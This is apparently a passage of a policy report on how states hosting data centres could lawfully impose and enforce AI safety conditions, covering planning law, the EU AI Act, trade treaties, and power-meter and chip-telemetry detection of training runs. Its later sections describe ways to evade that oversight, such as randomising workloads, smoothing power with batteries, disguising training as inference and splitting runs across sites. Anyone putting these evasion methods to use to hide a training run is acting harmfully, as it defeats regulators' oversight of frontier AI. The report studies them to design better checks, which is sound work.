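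Safety conditions may not have to pass these tests. In a concurring opinion in *Sheetz*, Justice Sotomayor argued that the tests apply only if the same demand would have been a taking outside the permit process. A state can normally order a company to file a report without paying compensation. But trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could owe compensation for disclosing a pesticide company's data after promising to keep it confidential. A host state that received training plans or test results would need to state from the start who could see them.

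On-site checks are also easier to defend as a condition of a permit. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms. Justice Breyer objected that the ruling threatened many kinds of government inspection. According to a post on a Lewis & Clark Law School blog, the majority answered that there is an exception for access an owner grants in return for a permit, licence or registration. The legal journalist Amy Howe, in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*, reports that Chief Justice Roberts expected the ruling to leave health and safety inspections intact for this reason.

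No court seems to have ruled on a permit condition about AI safety, so the table gives predictions.

| Safety condition | As an English planning condition | Under the US Takings Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training runs | Probably unlawful, since it concerns what the occupier computes | Probably lawful if officials protect trade secrets |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Probably unlawful for the same reason | Probably lawful, though a duty to hand over the model itself would be riskier |
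| Security of model weights | Lawful for fences, guards and layout, but doubtful for software and staff vetting | Probably lawful |
| Authority to order a pause | Probably unlawful unless the reason is a local effect such as noise | Depends on how long the pause lasts and how much it costs the owner |

The American column is more favourable only because it leaves out whether an agency has the statute it needs to act. County planning boards and state water agencies rarely have one that mentions AI models.

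### Lawsuits against moratoria

American developers have begun to challenge local halts on data centres. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), written by lawyers with developers in mind, lists their main arguments. Developers can argue that the council lacked the power to impose the halt, used a resolution where it needed an ordinance, or defined "data centre" so broadly that the halt covers a server room in a local business. They can also argue that the halt lasts too long. Courts often accept a pause of up to about 12 months while officials write permanent rules, but they are more suspicious of an open-ended one, because a permanent ban on a lawful use of land is generally illegal.

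Three of the cases the article cites date from May and June 2026. In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer challenged a moratorium on large electrical connections, arguing that only the state's utility commission could regulate electricity demand. Other developers sued Hill County, Texas, and the city of Urbana, Ohio, in federal court. Courts have issued few rulings so far. A developer's constitutional claims are strongest once it has spent money on physical work, but states differ on when it gains a protected right to continue.

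A town that stopped data centres until AI was safe would have trouble with nearly all of these arguments. It could not say when the halt would end or what its officials would do in the meantime, and it would have to explain why it treated one kind of industrial building differently from the rest. State laws on AI itself face a separate risk, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

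A federal moratorium like the one in the Sanders bill would avoid the arguments about local powers but not the Takings Clause problem for companies with half-built sites.

### Ireland and the EU AI Act

Ireland has less freedom than the UK or the United States because it must follow the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act is meant to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. EU lawyers call this approach maximum harmonisation. Where it applies, a member state must set aside conflicting national rules and cannot add stricter ones.

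The EU AI Act already contains versions of three of the four safety conditions. A company that provides a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model for serious risks and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Only the Commission can enforce these duties. An Irish agency that imposed its own version on the same companies would have a weak legal case.

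Ireland has more room to set conditions on models that nobody has yet put on the EU market. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) lists research, testing and development before a product reaches the market among the activities the Act does not cover. It also notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. A training run in Dublin for a model that a company never sells in Europe could therefore fall outside the Act.

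Lawyers could reasonably disagree about what that means, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Ireland could argue that the Act cannot stop a member state from regulating an activity to which the Act does not apply. It could add that the bar on national restrictions comes from a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides judges but creates no rule, and that the recital mentions AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. A developer would reply that the recital mentions "development" and that the EU left research out of the Act so that companies could do it freely. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) identified this difficulty in the first draft, which covered all AI systems but placed most of its duties on the high-risk ones. Member states might therefore lose the power to regulate systems on which the EU had imposed almost no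 duties.

The Act lets member states make some choices, such as whether police may use live facial recognition. Under the European Commission's *Recital 37*, a government may allow it within the Act's limits, allow only part of it, or not allow it at all. The Act offers no such choice on training runs.

National security is a better ground, because the Act leaves it to member states and does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or security purposes. A rule against foreign spies stealing model weights would fit quite well. A general duty to test models would fit less well, and the Court of Justice does not accept that a measure concerns national security merely because a government says so.

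### Rules on grid access and permits in the EU

The Irish grid companies could not impose a safety condition on their own. Article 6 of the EU's 2019 Electricity Directive requires member states to give users access to the networks on objective, non-discriminatory terms. An operator may refuse access if it lacks the capacity, but must give reasons based on objective, technical and economic criteria. The CRU can defend its rule on dispatchable generation on these grounds, because new demand without new supply uses up capacity, but it could not defend a rule on model testing this way.

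Under Article 9, governments may impose public service obligations on electricity companies. The permitted subjects are security (including security of supply), regularity, quality and price of supply, and environmental protection. Ireland's 80 per cent renewable rule is close to the last of these. A court would have to read "security" very broadly for it to cover the behaviour of software.

EU law may soon leave even less room for slow or unusual permits. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030. According to Arthur Cox, developers should by then be able to get all permits to build and run a data centre in under 18 months, or 12 months in acceleration zones. Each member state where companies are adding capacity would have to designate at least one zone within six months of the law taking effect.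 The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, mentions risk assessments by member states, but these concern Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

A government could meet these deadlines if its safety condition applied once the site was running. It would struggle if officials had to approve a model first, since developers usually do not know 18 months ahead exactly what they will train. The proposal, like the AI Act, is marked as relevant to the European Economic Area, so Norway would probably have to follow it too.

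### What Johor controls

Malaysia's constitution sorts subjects of legislation into three lists. The federal parliament legislates on one, the states on another, and both on the third, although federal law prevails in a conflict.

| Subject | Who has power |
|---|---|
| Land | State |
| Rivers within one state | State |
| Treated water supply and services | Shared since a constitutional amendment in 2005 |
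| Town and country planning | Shared, largely under a federal Act of 1976 that local authorities apply |
| Electricity | Federal |
| Trade, commerce and industry | Federal |
| AI | Not listed |

Article 77 of Malaysia's constitution gives the states power over any subject not on a legislative list. Johor could therefore claim the power to regulate AI, but the federal government would probably answer that AI companies fall under trade and industry and that training runs may affect national security, both federal subjects. The federal argument looks stronger, and the planned Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill would strengthen it further if it covered what data centres compute.

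Johor's best legal tool is its power over land. Under section 120 of the National Land Code, a state can attach express conditions to land when it grants title and, as a last resort, take back the land if the owner breaches them. It can also set conditions when an owner asks to change the permitted use, for example from plantation to industry. These conditions normally cover things like the type of building or crop. A duty to report training runs would be new, and an owner could argue that the state was using its land powers to regulate industry.

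Malaysia's planning and environmental rules are no better suited to safety conditions, because they concern the site and its effects. The federal tax scheme for data centres, as Rajah & Tann Asia describe it, is more promising. New companies can qualify for an allowance of up to 100 per cent of their capital spending for five or ten years, provided they meet efficiency targets. At the 24 per cent corporate tax rate, that is worth up to RM240 million for every RM1 billion invested. Developers are free to decline the allowance, so the federal government could attach a safety condition to it much more easily than to a planning decision.

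### Trade commitments

The main trade rules on data centres are in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty. It restricts governments mostly in the sectors that each has chosen to open, and many have opened computer services. In those sectors a government may not limit the number of suppliers or the volume of their services, or favour its own companies, unless it reserved the right to do so. In a 2005 case about American laws against online betting, the WTO's appeal judges held that a total ban amounts to a limit of zero. A long moratorium on commercial data centres could therefore be harder to defend under the treaty than a safety condition, which limits neither the number nor the size of data centres.

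Norway's planned limits on global cloud companies may cause it legal problems, because foreign companies could cite them as evidence of discrimination. A safety condition that applied to every developer above a compute threshold would be easier to defend, even if all those developers were American.

GATS also has exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or public order, and for a government's essential security interests. The security exception gives a government much more discretion but covers only certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. Enforcement is weak because the WTO's appeal body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

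Bilateral deals may matter more for a country like Malaysia, which depends on American chips. In October 2025, Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States and promised not to require American companies to hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. The agreement takes effect only after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. Its value to Malaysia also fell in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them.

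If the agreement applied, requiring notice of a training run would probably not breach it, since a company can report the size of a run without revealing how it works. Demanding a copy of the weights probably would breach it. Testing in which evaluators only send questions to a model and study its answers would carry a risk between these two, which the host could reduce by letting the American government's own evaluators do the testing. The trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP, to which Malaysia and Singapore belong, has a narrower rule on source code that covers mass-market software. The United States is not a member.

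### The Moorburg dispute

An investment treaty lets a foreign company claim damages directly from a government, before arbitrators instead of the country's own judges. The best-known dispute over water conditions concerns Moorburg, a coal-fired power plant that the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall built on the river Elbe in Hamburg. The city approved the plant in September 2008 but, to protect fish, limited how much cooling water it could take from the river and how much it could warm the river. Vattenfall, which had already started building, argued that the limits were stricter than the city had led it to expect and would make the plant uneconomic.

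In 2009 Vattenfall brought a €1.4 billion claim against Germany over the conditions in a Hamburg water permit. It sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. The two sides settled in 2010, and the tribunal recorded the settlement in March 2011. Under the settlement, Hamburg issued a less strict permit and Vattenfall dropped its claim, so the tribunal never decided whether the original conditions had broken the treaty.

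The settlement resolved a claim that Hamburg had protected the river too much, but the city also faced claims that it had protected it too little. An environmental group challenged the permit in the city's higher administrative court, which in 2013 stopped the plant from using river water for once-through cooling. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that Germany had authorised the plant without properly assessing the harm to protected fish. Moorburg opened commercially in 2015 and closed in 2021.

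In a similar dispute over AI, a company would have little to complain about if the safety condition had been in its original permit, because investors often base their claims on the expectations that a government created when they invested. A host that followed Vernon's logic and added conditions after construction would run a greater legal risk, especially if it gave itself the power to order a pause. The government may still win. In 2016 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules, largely because they accepted the state's right to protect public health.

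Whether a company can bring a claim depends on its nationality. The Energy Charter Treaty covers only the energy sector. Neither Ireland nor Malaysia has a modern investment treaty with the United States, so American owners there would generally have to use the local courts or invest through a subsidiary in a third country. Singaporean and Japanese companies are better protected in Malaysia because the CPTPP gives them access to arbitration. One example is DayOne, a Johor operator headquartered in Singapore.

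### Hosts that give up control

Some governments have instead offered to exempt foreign data from their own laws. Estonia, which keeps most of its public records digitally, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to store copies in a data centre there. Luxembourg treats the servers much like an embassy, so its officials may not access or search them without Estonia's consent. The arrangement, known as a data embassy, protects Estonia's records if an invader or a cyberattack disables the systems at home. Bahrain applied a similar idea to commercial customers in a 2018 law that allows foreign customers' data in its data centres to remain subject to the law of their home country.

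Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, goes further and was written with AI in mind. It proposes three kinds of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would use a data centre for its own purposes, with privileges like those of an embassy.
- In an extended hub, a private operator would run the site under the law of a foreign government that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
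- In a virtual hub, a provider would serve customers whose content stayed under the law of a designated foreign country, and Saudi courts would help to enforce orders from that country's courts.

A host that adopted such a law would find it hard to impose safety conditions later, since it would have agreed with foreign governments not to interfere. The training could still be regulated under the foreign country's law. If an American company trained a model in an extended hub under American law, any US rules on training would apply there, and Saudi Arabia would have agreed not to obstruct them. But a developer might be able to choose a country with few such rules.

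### Routes that look open

The legally safest option is a new statute. It can define a compute threshold, name the agency that will judge the test results, and set out when the agency may order a pause and how the company can appeal. The courts in British Columbia accepted the refusal to supply electricity to cryptocurrency miners because the government had broad statutory powers to order it, and a clear law on training runs would be an even firmer basis. Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator takes this approach. In the EU, the statute would have to be limited to matters the AI Act leaves open or rest on national security, so Ireland might achieve more by asking for a change to the Act.

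A licence to operate a data centre can carry safety conditions if the licensing law includes AI safety among its purposes. Norway has not yet written its licensing law, so it could still include that purpose.

A host can also write safety terms into a contract for its own land or power. Singapore already chooses among applicants on broad grounds, and British Columbia allocates power to AI projects by competition. The AI Now Institute points out that the US Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress full authority over federal land, including authority to set conditions on its use. The safety terms in Biden's Executive Order 14141 likewise depended on federal ownership of the sites. A company that had signed such a contract would find it hard to argue later that the terms were a surprise. The contract would need to bind later tenants as well as the company that built the site.

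Where planners cannot impose a safety condition, a government can still offer developers a benefit in return for a promise to meet it. According to Clark and colleagues, "exceptionally strategic" projects that meet the tests in the UK's voluntary Data Centre Covenant will be able to use gas turbines and other on-site generation while they wait for a grid connection. The government could add a test on securing model weights to the existing ones on environmental standards and skills. It would have to keep the promise out of the planning decision, or a neighbour could challenge the permission on the same ground as Mr Wright.

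## How a host could check what a training run does

A lawful safety condition does little if officials cannot tell when a developer breaks it. They need to know whether anyone is training a model in a data centre, how large the run is and who is responsible for it. Host states already collect some relevant records for other reasons, and they could add better power meters.

### What meters, plans and deliveries reveal

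| Record | Is training under way? | How large is it? | Whose is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electricity meter | Sometimes suggests it | Upper limit | Site operator only |
| Fast power meter | Usually, unless the operator smooths the load | Weak evidence | Site operator only |
| Water meter | No | Rough check on the electricity figures | Site operator only |
| Building plans | No, only whether the site suits training | Maximum power | Applicant, sometimes the tenant |
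| Chip deliveries | No | Upper limit on speed | Buyer of the chips |

The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training usually keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, so its hourly power use resembles a large factory's. Inference follows users' requests, which are harder to predict. If a 100 MW site draws nearly the same power day and night for three weeks, its grid company has some reason to suspect training. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar.

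A site's total electricity use limits how much training it could have done. At the earlier estimate of 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 46 GWh if the chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed, and about 19 GWh if they run at peak speed throughout. A site that used 10 GWh in a month could not have completed such a run in that month, unless its chips were much more efficient than the current average. Higher electricity use would be only weak evidence of such a run, because the site could have used the electricity for inference.

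Water-use data adds almost nothing to a host's check on a training run, because servers under the same load need the same cooling whatever they compute. A site with closed-loop cooling may draw hardly any water while it trains a model at full power.

Building plans that show dense racks and liquid cooling suggest AI, but not which kind. They are more useful for finding what a developer has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors compare a data centre with its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, and look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared computers. Cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with the chips or moved them. Suppliers' records and infrared satellite images could help to find entire undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)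 is less optimistic about finding hidden data centres and recommends tracking the chips instead.

A host that records chip deliveries, as Malaysia plans to, can work out how fast a site could train a model. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents would take 58 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, as calculated earlier. The delivery records name the buyer, but the buyer may rent the chips to someone else.

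### Recognising training from its power use

In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results. Their power draw falls by around 30 per cent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In April 2026 Ansari found no published figures on how often a power meter would mistake other work for training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since supplied some from simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They generated five-minute power recordings for sites where either a large training run or an inference service takes 90 per cent of the AI power and eight small training jobs take the rest. They then wrote a program to look for the rhythm of a large run in the power use. That rhythm drifts when an overheated chip or a congested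 cable slows the whole cluster, so the program tracks its changing frequency with a method borrowed from sonar.

The program detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the recordings that contained no training run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency did just as well when the rhythm was steady, but detected only 23 per cent of runs when the rhythm drifted moderately.

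The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Ordinary billing meters record totals over much longer periods, so a host would need to install its own meter.

A 1 per cent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a day's recordings into one verdict, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

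They also tried eight ways to hide a run. The best was to vary the amount of work in each cycle at random, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. The full-day test still detected 87 per cent of these runs. This method doesn't slow the machines, but the model learns less from the same computation, so training needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, the 58-day run would take 112 days. The 93 per cent figure comes from a tiny model with 30 million weights, and the figure for a frontier model could be quite different.

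The method also searches only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss a run that took ten seconds over each adjustment unless the host widened the search. Some inference done in large batches has a regular cycle too, so it could look like training. The main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real cluster.

A large battery could hide a training run's power swings from the meter by discharging while the chips calculate and recharging while they exchange results. An operator might install one simply to steady its load, since grid companies dislike fluctuations, and Statnett is already writing limits on them for Norwegian data centres. To keep the grid stable and still see the swings, a host would have to put its meter between the battery and the servers, or on the battery itself.

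Readings from inside the machines give more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. A program that learned from the records distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and mistook about 3 per cent of the non-training samples for training.

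Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work, for example by mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retraining the program on each new disguise. In the last round, the evader had full knowledge of how the program worked. Even after retraining on similar disguises, the program caught only 43 to 87 per cent of the attempts it had not seen.

Hiding training is difficult because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, since the machine also has to work out how to change the weights. However, the experiments used at most eight chips at a time, while frontier runs use many thousands. The results also depend on readings that the operator cannot falsify. A customer who rents the chips usually cannot falsify them, but a company that owns the chips might be able to.

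### What the compute provider knows

A compute provider can supply most of the information that a meter doesn't record. It has the customer's name and payment details, and it knows how many chips the customer rented, for how long and how they are connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that providers already collect this information for billing, and that customers can hardly falsify the usage records. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented gives an upper limit on the computation used in the customer's training.

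Many providers record power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running well. During a large training run, the chips exchange a lot of data with each other and very little with the internet. But providers do not normally look at customers' code or data, so they may be able to tell that a run is large without knowing what kind of model it will produce.

In October 2023 the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and providers to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast internal connections. By the conversion used above, the cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, or 67 MW. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A cluster threshold suits a host state well because a cluster stays where it is and the host already licenses the building.

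Ansari criticises such rules because governments relied on companies' own figures and had no independent way to check them. The problem is worst where the developer owns the data centre, because the developer is then reporting on itself. A host could at least compare the report with its electricity and delivery records. If a provider declared 20,000 chips at a site that drew 100 MW, for example, officials would want to know what was using the rest of the power.

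Some data-centre operators rent out only space and power, and their tenants bring their own machines. A reporting duty would therefore have to fall on whoever controls the chips, and the landlord would have to name that company. American companies run many of the largest sites outside the United States, so some of them might consult the US government before answering.

### Hardware checks that work now and those that need new chips

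Ansari rated 20 checks and controls by how close they are to practical use. The table lists those most relevant to a host state.

| Check or control | What it could do | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Show who rented how many chips | Works now |
| Programs that recognise training | Tell training from other work | Works now if the operator cooperates |
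| Inspection on site | Confirm that the declared chips are there | Works now |
| Timing of signals to a chip | Show roughly where the chip is | Needs some engineering |
| Chip register | Follow each chip from factory to scrapping | Needs some engineering |
| Tamper-resistant counter | Measure the computation a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Show which computation produced a model | Needs research and development |
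| Off-switch in the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development |

Checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request that only that chip can answer. No signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds of the request must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. This could show that a chip has left Norway for the Middle East, but it would be much less useful for telling whether a chip is in Johor or neighbouring Singapore.

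Proof of training is a more ambitious idea. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which each chip would occasionally save the weights it was working on and log a hash of them, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. Inspectors would later sample some chips and ask the developer to account for their logs. A developer might try to evade this check by using more chips for less time, so that many of them saved nothing.

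In one scheme, chips save copies of the weights they are training, and an inspector later checks a sample of the chips. The scheme comes with a proof that spreading a run over more chips for less time does not make it harder to detect. Suppose each chip saves its weights once every ten days. A run on 10,000 chips for ten days leaves a saved copy on all of them. The same run on 100,000 chips for one day leaves a copy on about one chip in ten, which is again 10,000 chips. If the country hosts a million chips, 1 per cent of them hold evidence, and an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding some. This works only if the inspector can sample every chip that took part, including any in other countries.

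Nvidia's H100 already counts some operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, a host could expect to start relying on them sometime between about 2032 and 2035. Meanwhile, its permits could require operators to install chips with secure counters once they are available. A small host cannot make Nvidia design these chips, though the United States might be able to.

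### Size is easier to check than safety

None of these methods shows whether a model is dangerous, since two training runs of the same size can look identical on a meter. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that a compute provider cannot yet even confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test without seeing the developer's code or data.

Secure areas on a chip, which even the machine's owner cannot read, might eventually let a host confirm a model's test results. The chip would sign a record that a certain test ran on a certain model and produced a certain score. According to Ansari, the secure areas built into AI accelerators do not yet work across many chips at once.

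For now, someone has to examine the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how simple notice of a training run could develop into a duty to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators have to write one before they run a plant. For a training run, it would cover the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the security of the weights and the plan for testing. An expert would then have to judge whether the argument was sound.

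Security is easier to judge than dangerous capabilities. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A host's inspectors could check doors and guards themselves, but they would need specialists to judge the software.

Small states could share those specialists, or rely on a foreign institute. Belfield lists Singapore and the EU's AI Office among the members of an international network of AI safety institutes, but not Malaysia or Norway. There is a precedent in aviation, where small countries routinely accept aircraft types that American or European regulators have certified.

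An AI institute is in a weaker position than an aviation regulator. Britain's institute tests models by agreement with developers, so it may have no right to pass the results to another government. It also tends to test models shortly before release, while the host needs tests before or during training. An institute in a developer's home country may come under pressure to protect a national champion, and a new government can close it or change its purpose. A host could reduce these risks by accepting tests from several institutes and requiring developers, as a licence condition, to consent to the sharing of results.

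The host would still have to decide which results were unacceptable. An institute can report that a model helped a beginner through most steps of a cyberattack, but ministers would have to make the political decision about whether that justifies stopping a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A small team of officials would have to advise them.

### One condition, from application to breach

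Suppose a host licenses data centres to operate, as Norway intends to, and its law allows AI safety conditions. One condition requires anyone planning a training run of 10^26 FLOP or more to give 60 days' notice and let an approved institute test the model.

An operator applies to run a 100 MW site. The licence requires it to put the same duty into every customer's contract and to allow inspections. The host installs its own fast meter on the cables to the servers. When the chips arrive, the operator declares how many there are and who controls them.

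A developer rents a third of the site, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. It sends a notice stating the run's expected size, any other sites involved, the security measures and the model it will start from. Before the run, the institute tests the developer's previous model. The provider counts chip-hours during the run and alerts the host at set fractions of the threshold, an idea Ansari reports from earlier work. At this speed the run would reach a quarter of the threshold on day 15 and half on day 29, when the institute could test a saved copy. The institute would test the finished model before anyone outside the company used it.

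Now suppose the developer gives no notice and tells the provider it is running inference. The host's meter would probably still raise an alarm within a day or so, because Kimpson and colleagues' program detected every simulated run even when they cut training's share of the AI power to a fifth. Officials ask the provider for its records, which show 50,000 closely connected chips and little internet traffic. The developer says it is processing a large batch of documents, which is possible, and the host sends an inspector.

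If this takes two weeks, the run will be about a quarter complete by the end. Officials have good reason not to suspend it on meter readings alone, because the developer might be telling the truth and, at the Stargate programme's building costs, idling a third of the site for two weeks would waste about $15 million.

Once the inspector confirms the breach, the host orders the provider to suspend the developer's account. Providers can do this within minutes and already do it to customers who break their terms. But the developer may have a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, so a stronger penalty would be one it cannot avoid by leaving, such as losing a deposit it paid before renting the chips. If the developer owns its site, the host could also refuse it permission to install the next generation of chips. Belfield similarly suggests making a company's access to large numbers of advanced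 chips depend on its compliance.

### Ways around the threshold

The same developer could train for 19 days in each of three countries and stay at a third of the threshold in each. It could also split the run among three providers in one country. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers track how fast a customer computes as well as the total, since a customer using 50,000 chips is worth questioning even if it leaves after three weeks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests that providers share records to identify a single customer behind several purchases. A host could require this within its own territory but would need agreements with other hosts to do it across borders.

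A run that uses several sites at once leaves more evidence. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights, traffic between sites would average about 16 gigabits a second. A network company could notice that, though a cloud company might already send far more between its sites. The chips at each site would still work in step, so a fast meter could detect the rhythm. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, but the largest models are many times that size.

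Later training stages are harder to cover. After the main run, developers train a model further on smaller sets of data or on practice tasks, often with far less computation. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in Texas, bring it to Johor, and use 10^25 FLOP there to make it much better at finding flaws in software. Johor would receive no notice, even though it hosted the stage that mattered. Ansari lists other gaps, for instance that a small model can learn from a larger one's answers and that a developer can enlarge a model after training it below the threshold.

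If the host counted all the computation that had gone into a model, a local company would have to give notice even for slightly adapting a large, freely available one. A sensible rule might require notice only when the developer adds at least 1 per cent to the model's total computation. The host could not easily use the meter to distinguish a permitted adaptation from a prohibited one.

Much lower thresholds would close some of these gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. A 100 MW site could reach 10^22 FLOP in under three minutes and 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. Notice and occasional visits could not enforce such limits, so the proposal would give inspectors continuous physical access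 to the chips. The United States and China would lead the proposed treaty, but a single host that demanded the same would probably lose its customers.

### Cutting the power

Host states already know how to use disconnection as a sanction, but disconnecting a shared site hurts every customer. At Stargate's building costs, the 100 MW site in the example has to earn about $3.1 million a day, and $2.1 million of that would come from companies that had done nothing wrong. If one of those companies managed a hospital's records, disconnecting the site could do more immediate harm than the training run.

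A partial cut is better. If a host had the power to lower a site's maximum import capacity, as the Irish grid companies do, it could reduce the example site's limit by a third. The operator would then have to decide whose machines to turn off, and would presumably choose those of the developer that caused the problem, if its contracts allowed it.

The site might also keep running after the host cuts it off from the grid. Most data centres have backup generators and batteries, and *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a way to build AI training sites that can run on their own power. Ireland's rule on generation at smaller sites helps the grid but makes disconnection a weaker threat. To shut down a site with its own power, a host would also need the legal authority to stop the gas supply or the generators.

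Many of the largest AI sites have only one user, so cutting their power would affect the intended company. But a site the size of New Carlisle draws more than the 900 MW that the Irish grid can safely lose at once. A host would have to reduce the supply in steps, which would give the developer plenty of time to save its work.
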